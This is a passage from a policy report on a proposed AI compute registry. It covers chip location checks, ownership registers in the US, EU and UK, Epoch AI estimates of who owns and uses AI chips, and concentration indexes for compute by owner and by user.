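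Chips could also help confirm their location by answering signals from servers at known places, because a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is small compared with the price of the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". However, according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately said they could do it. Nvidia didn't comment. The signals can show that a chip has moved, but not that its owner has rented it to someone else.

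A size threshold would remove most small buyers from the registry. The draft treaty's notes suggest that governments could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that finding sites with 1,000 is uncertain and those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A registry meant to track concentrated power could start at 10,000, about 1% of Abilene's capacity. The threshold would need to apply to the combined compute a company owns, operates or uses, because otherwise a developer with ten sites of 9,000 each would not have to register.

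*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep chips in fewer, larger data centers. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also give the largest cloud companies more power to withhold compute, so a registry meant to expose concentrated control shouldn't depend on it.

### Trade secrets and attackers

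Some information in the sample entry would be commercially valuable. If D's rivals knew that its contract ended in December 2030, they could try to reserve the same chips first. C could charge D more if it knew that D's other contracts were ending too. Sastry and colleagues warn that detailed reports on compute use would attract spies, and that staff moving between the regulator and the companies could take secrets with them. They also ask how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse a chip registry. A government that could see who depended on each data center would know which operator to pressure to stop a particular developer.

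Restricting public access would address some of these objections. The forum proposal favors making everything public by default, but a registry could publish each company's total and show serial numbers, contract dates and identity documents only to regulators. A 2022 ruling by the EU's highest court against general public access to beneficial-ownership registers also supports limiting access to personal data. Regulators could still misuse the data, so independent auditors or a court would need to oversee their searches.

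The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit tracking features to locate or disable chips in military and other sensitive systems. This objection applies more strongly to live tracking than to a written register. The House version of the bill states that it doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, and says the department must prioritize reducing security risks when it considers stronger features.

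Attackers would learn less from a list of large commercial sites than from a list of military ones, because the commercial sites' buildings and power lines are hard to hide and Epoch AI already publishes estimates for many of them. A public registry could leave out military sites, but its totals would then understate how much compute governments control.

### Countries that don't join

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement that would restrict nonmembers' access to the most advanced chips. The draft treaty includes a similar penalty. Such restrictions would give countries that depend on imported chips a strong incentive to join, but the incentive would be weaker for China, which makes its own. The United States might not accept full membership either, since the House version of the Chip Security Act exempts chips on American soil.

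Comparing chipmakers' sales with owners' registrations could reveal some of the chips missing from a partial registry. Suppose chipmakers in member countries reported selling 10 million H100-equivalents, and owners had registered 8.5 million. The other 1.5 million would be in nonmember countries, below the size threshold, retired without a report, or held by owners who had failed to register them. Chips from factories outside the agreement would be missing from both figures, so the real gap could be larger.

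## What public data show about who owns and who uses AI compute

Without a compute registry, anyone outside the industry has to combine two kinds of evidence. Company registers and stock-exchange filings name people and firms, and they carry legal weight because a false entry can bring a penalty, but they rarely mention chips. The other kind is estimates of chip sales and data centers, which count machines and usually trace them no further than a large company. Most of these estimates come from one research institute, Epoch AI.

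### US ownership records

The United States hosts a large share of the world's AI compute, but its government now collects very little information about who owns the companies involved. The Corporate Transparency Act's ownership-reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. The Treasury stopped enforcing it against domestic companies in March 2025 and permanently ended their duty to report in August 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. About 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report, less than 0.1% of the number originally covered.

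FinCEN will also delete most of the data it had collected. According to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), the deletion covers data on anyone the bureau reasonably believes to be a US person, for instance because their record includes an American passport. Bisanz and colleagues expect FinCEN to do this only once, and data on Americans that companies file after February 10, 2027 will stay in the system. The public could never search this database, so the deletion mainly affects investigators.

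The remaining reports leave out Americans. Suppose vehicle V were a Cayman Islands company registered to do business in Texas. V would have to report P, who has a 32% stake in it, if P were Canadian but not if P were American. A foreign investment fund controlled only by Americans doesn't have to report anyone. Banks must still ask corporate customers about their owners when the customers open an account, so V's bank might be the only institution with P's name on file. FinCEN plans to revise that requirement too.

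### European registers

EU countries have kept beneficial ownership registers since a 2015 directive, and a 2018 directive opened them to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down general public access, ruling that it violated privacy and data protection rights. The replacement rules give access to people with a "legitimate interest" in preventing money laundering. According to Transparency International EU, journalists, academics and civil society groups working on money laundering are presumed to qualify.

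Since November 10, 2026, a register has had to answer a request within 12 working days, though it can extend the deadline by another 12. A successful applicant gets a certificate valid for three years and can see each beneficial owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake, along with past owners and a description of the control structure. The register must not tell the owner which journalist or campaign group viewed this information.

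These rules would help a reporter who suspects that dirty money paid for a data center. A researcher who only wants to know how concentrated compute has become has a weaker claim to access, because the legitimate interest must concern money laundering or related crimes. Some countries are more open than EU law requires. Latvia, for example, publishes its ownership data. But even an open register would list V's owners but not C's lease or D's contract.

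Anyone can search the UK register of people with significant control for free and without asking permission. It gives stakes in broad bands, such as more than 25% and up to 50%, and an entry can stop at another British company. If V and fund F were both British companies, V's entry would name F, and a reader would have to open F's entry to find P and R. The weaknesses of self-reported data apply here too.

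### What listed companies disclose

Stock-exchange filings are the best public evidence on large companies, because auditors check the accounts and investors can sue over false statements. They identify large shareholders and report spending, leases and debt, but seldom give the number of AI chips a company has. US accounting rules require a company to report the revenue from each customer that provides 10% or more of its total, but let it leave out the customer's name.

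The cloud company CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus is unusually informative because it gives both the company's number of GPUs and the power capacity of its data centers. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts during 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI calculates that an H100 or H200 needs about 1,454 watts, including its share of the power for the server and other equipment, so nearly all the new chips were probably H100s or H200s.

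For 2025, CoreWeave reported its power, which reached 850 megawatts, but not its number of chips. Epoch AI combined the power figure with estimates of which chips Nvidia was selling and concluded that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. As a check, Epoch multiplied the number of chips by typical rental prices and got revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. Most other owners publish too little data for this check.

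### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI starts with the total number of chips sold. When it released its sales dataset on January 8, 2026, the total exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI later estimated that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips sold by dividing revenue from each type of chip by an estimated average price, so the count is sensitive to that price. It estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion outside China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

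In late 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. This allows a partial check of Epoch AI's model, which estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. That is good accuracy for a model built from public accounts, but nobody has published an equivalent check for most other chips. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, and takes its Huawei figures from outside analysts.

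Epoch AI next divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia said that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter to January 2026, but it doesn't publish each customer's share. Epoch AI therefore takes analysts' estimates and adjusts them to fit the buyers' reported spending. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024, and Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025 because Meta's capital spending had grown so fast. It also assumes that the largest buyers get discounts of 5% to 10%, which gives them 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies.

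Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. It counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's, estimates xAI's compute from data center capacity, and identifies official sales to China largely from the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for that market.

Epoch AI defines ownership informally, so it can disregard outside investors. For example, it credits all of Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center, to xAI, even though outside investors own part of it. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits the cloud company. In the invented example, it would therefore credit the chips to C rather than to V or D. Crediting C instead of V matches the lease test for the first link. It also means a company can sell its chips to a vehicle and lease them back without changing its place on the list.

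### The largest owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these come from TPUs, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Most figures below for the next four owners come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which uses the same dataset.

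| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Share of about 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | About 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000, including chips not yet installed | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 550,000 | 3% |
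| Everyone else, by subtraction | About 3.3 million | 17% |

The five largest owners had 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its newsletter gives lower, rounded figures of "about two-thirds" and about 60%, without explaining the difference. According to Synergy Research Group, the largest companies have a smaller share, 48%, of all data center capacity, which includes ordinary computing.

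The last row of the table is a serious gap. It probably consists mostly of dozens of smaller cloud companies, plus businesses and research laboratories that buy their own chips. It also includes chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Adding them to the official figure would raise China's share from about 5% to between 6.5% and 13%. Neither share includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

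### From owners to users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a list of owners gives little information about them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) therefore estimates how much compute five American developers use for research and for training and running their models.

| Developer | Best estimate at the end of 2025, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of about 16 million running |
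|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The total of 16 million is lower than the 20 million sold because buyers need time to install chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter. With a delay of two quarters, about 12 million would have been running, and the five developers' combined share would rise from 38% to 51%.

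OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis, because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that power into compute using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. The main evidence for Google DeepMind is Google's statement that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The other half is split in unknown proportions between DeepMind's work and internal uses such as recommending videos, so DeepMind's range is wide, from 42% below OpenAI's best estimate to 46% above it.

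Epoch AI produces the ranges by having a computer draw thousands of random combinations of plausible values, then leaving out the highest and lowest 5% of the results. It acknowledges that choosing the plausible values involves some guesswork. A 90% range therefore describes Epoch AI's own uncertainty, unlike a pollster's margin of error, which comes from a random sample.

The definition of use also affects the ranking. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft runs the machines and OpenAI gets part of the revenue. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't have operational control over it. Including it might increase that total by around 25%, or roughly 436,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the gap between OpenAI and DeepMind.

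All these figures are now almost a year old. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The world total tripled during 2025, so buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. At the same rate of sales growth, they would add another 33 million in 2026, for a total of about 53 million. Individual developers' compute spending can grow faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

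### Individual data centers

Epoch AI's database of large AI data centers is closer to direct observation. Its researchers use construction permits and counts of cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power a site can use, and from that how many chips it holds. For Abilene, Epoch AI estimated about 250,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and 510,000 in March 2026. Its November figure of 1.02 million is more than half of what OpenAI used at all its sites at the end of 2025.

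These methods work well for huge campuses but poorly for chips spread across ordinary buildings. Epoch AI says the database still covers a minority of the world's AI compute. Satellite images also can't identify the customer. Colossus 1, for example, looked the same from above before and after SpaceX rented it to Anthropic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled an earlier dataset of large AI systems, warns that a machine's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because many systems are available through the cloud.

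### Who operates data centers outside the United States

Unlike Epoch AI's list of owners, the registry that Richardson and colleagues presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI records operators. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute" projects. They then read the underlying news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and searched by hand where the tool found nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion in total.

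The researchers recorded up to 26 facts about each project, including the investment, the owner type and the nationality of the companies involved. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud service, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects had publicly disclosed chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

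| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Company from another country | 12% | Almost none |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects but many of the most expensive ones. They accounted for 56% of investment in projects that sources described as AI-related. Across all projects, their share of investment was 48%, or 75% if projects without a known operator are excluded.

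Richardson and colleagues use the 48% to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim some authority over. They start with a Synergy estimate that 54% of capacity is inside the United States and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. This counts every unidentified operator as non-American. Using 75% instead of 48% would give about 88%. But they found little public information about projects in China, and including more of those projects would lower the figure. Synergy's estimate also appears to cover only the data centers of the largest cloud companies, so 76% is a rough indication at best.

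The registry's biggest weakness for AI compute is its age, since data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024 and most of the AI chips now in use were sold after that. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have skewed the registry toward projects that governments promote and away from ordinary commercial ones. It is still useful for estimating how often a government's local data center depends on a foreign company to run it, which the owner list doesn't show.

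### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one company's share in percent. A market with one company scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten equal companies scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

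For owners, the calculation below uses Epoch AI's five largest, a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and rounded holdings of 5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.25 and 1 million:

25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,239

The other owners, who are unidentified, have 28.75% of the total between them. They add almost nothing to the index if they are all tiny, and about 139 if each is as large as Oracle, the most the ranking allows. They therefore have little effect on the index by owner, which is between about 1,240 and 1,380.

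For users, the calculation takes Epoch AI's best estimates for the five developers and assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running:

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

Unidentified users have 62% of the total, so their sizes greatly affect the index. If each were as large as OpenAI, the index would be about 970. Compute therefore looks less concentrated by user than by owner, and probably is, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

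The two datasets measure slightly different things. The owner figures count chips sold since 2022, including some that buyers haven't installed, while the user figures count capacity in operation. The owner list covers whole companies, but the user list covers only AI laboratories, so Google's compute for ranking ads is included only in the first. Leading Chinese developers are missing from the user list. Both lists count H100-equivalents as interchangeable, although Epoch AI notes that chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory and software.

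Rescaling each group of five to 100% before comparing them would be a mistake. The results, 2,441 for the owners and 2,219 for the users, look similar only because the calculation leaves out all other owners and users.

### The same machines under different tests

A fairer comparison takes only the 6.13 million H100-equivalents that the five developers use and attributes them twice. By user, the index is 2,219. Attributing them by owner requires knowing which provider supplies how much, and the contracts are private. Suppose that DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI use only their parents' chips, that Anthropic gets half its compute from Amazon and half from Google, and that OpenAI gets a third each from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The shares by owner are then:

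| Owner | Compute supplied to the five developers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.18 million | 35.5% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 16.3% |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 10.0% |
| Amazon | 0.60 million | 9.7% |
| Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 0.58 million each | 9.5% each |

The concentration index is about 1,993 by owner, lower than the 2,219 by user. But if Microsoft supplied all of OpenAI's compute, the index by owner would be about 2,532. Microsoft didn't supply all of it, since Oracle's chips at Abilene served OpenAI, but the true split could put the index by owner above or below the index by user. Public data therefore aren't enough to determine whether ownership or use of the compute that matters most to advanced AI is more concentrated.

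A rental can also change the index by user without changing the index by owner. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Counting them as used by Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI in the end-of-2025 figures would raise the index by user from 2,219 to about 2,359.

Counting strictly by legal title would have the opposite effect. If Google sold 1 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents to ten special purpose vehicles and leased them all back, its share of world compute by title would fall from 25% to 20%, and each vehicle would have 0.5%. The index for the world's owners would drop from 1,239 to about 1,017, although Google would still run all 5 million. If regulators used a title-based index, companies could lower it through financing alone.

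Google, Meta and SpaceX together own about 39% of the world's AI compute. Four people could have the final say over that share, because Zuckerberg controls Meta, Musk dominates SpaceX, and Page and Brin can control Google together. Nobody has comparable control over Microsoft or Amazon, which own another 30%, so an index calculated by person would have no obvious person to assign that compute to.

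The index by user is the better one for assessing who could train the most powerful model, and the index by owner is better for assessing who could cut others off, at least until better data on contracts exist. The technology analyst Carmi Levy, quoted by Network World, raises the second concern, warning that the largest cloud companies can influence "pricing, terms, and availability" for customers with no alternative.

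### Links missing from public sources

The missing information is mostly in somebody's files already:

| Missing link | Best public evidence | Who has the rest |
|---|---|---|
| How much each provider supplies to each developer, and when it can stop | Prospectuses, press releases and news reports | Both companies, their auditors and often their lenders |
| Who invests in the funds that own vehicles like V | Occasional announcements and bond documents | Fund managers, the companies that keep their records, and some banks |
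| Who rents from a reseller such as D | Almost none | The reseller, and sometimes the original provider |
| How a company divides compute between AI research and its other business | Executives' remarks and spending figures | The company's own managers |
| How much compute armed forces and intelligence agencies use | Published contracts, which leave out secret work | The agencies and their suppliers |
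| Where smuggled chips are | Indictments and estimates | Smugglers and buyers, and investigators in some cases |

Government use is easy to confuse with government ownership. Nvidia earned about 15% of its 2025 data center revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects backed by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects. A ministry may have reserved part of such a site for its own work, but neither the owner list nor the user list would show that reservation.

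Lenders may have the most complete view of the first two links. Before financing V, a bank would probably read the lease and C's contract with D, and check who was behind F. It would have no reason to add up D's compute at sites that other banks had financed. The Commerce Department can ask for customers' names when a company applies for an export license, but chips that stay in the United States don't need a license.
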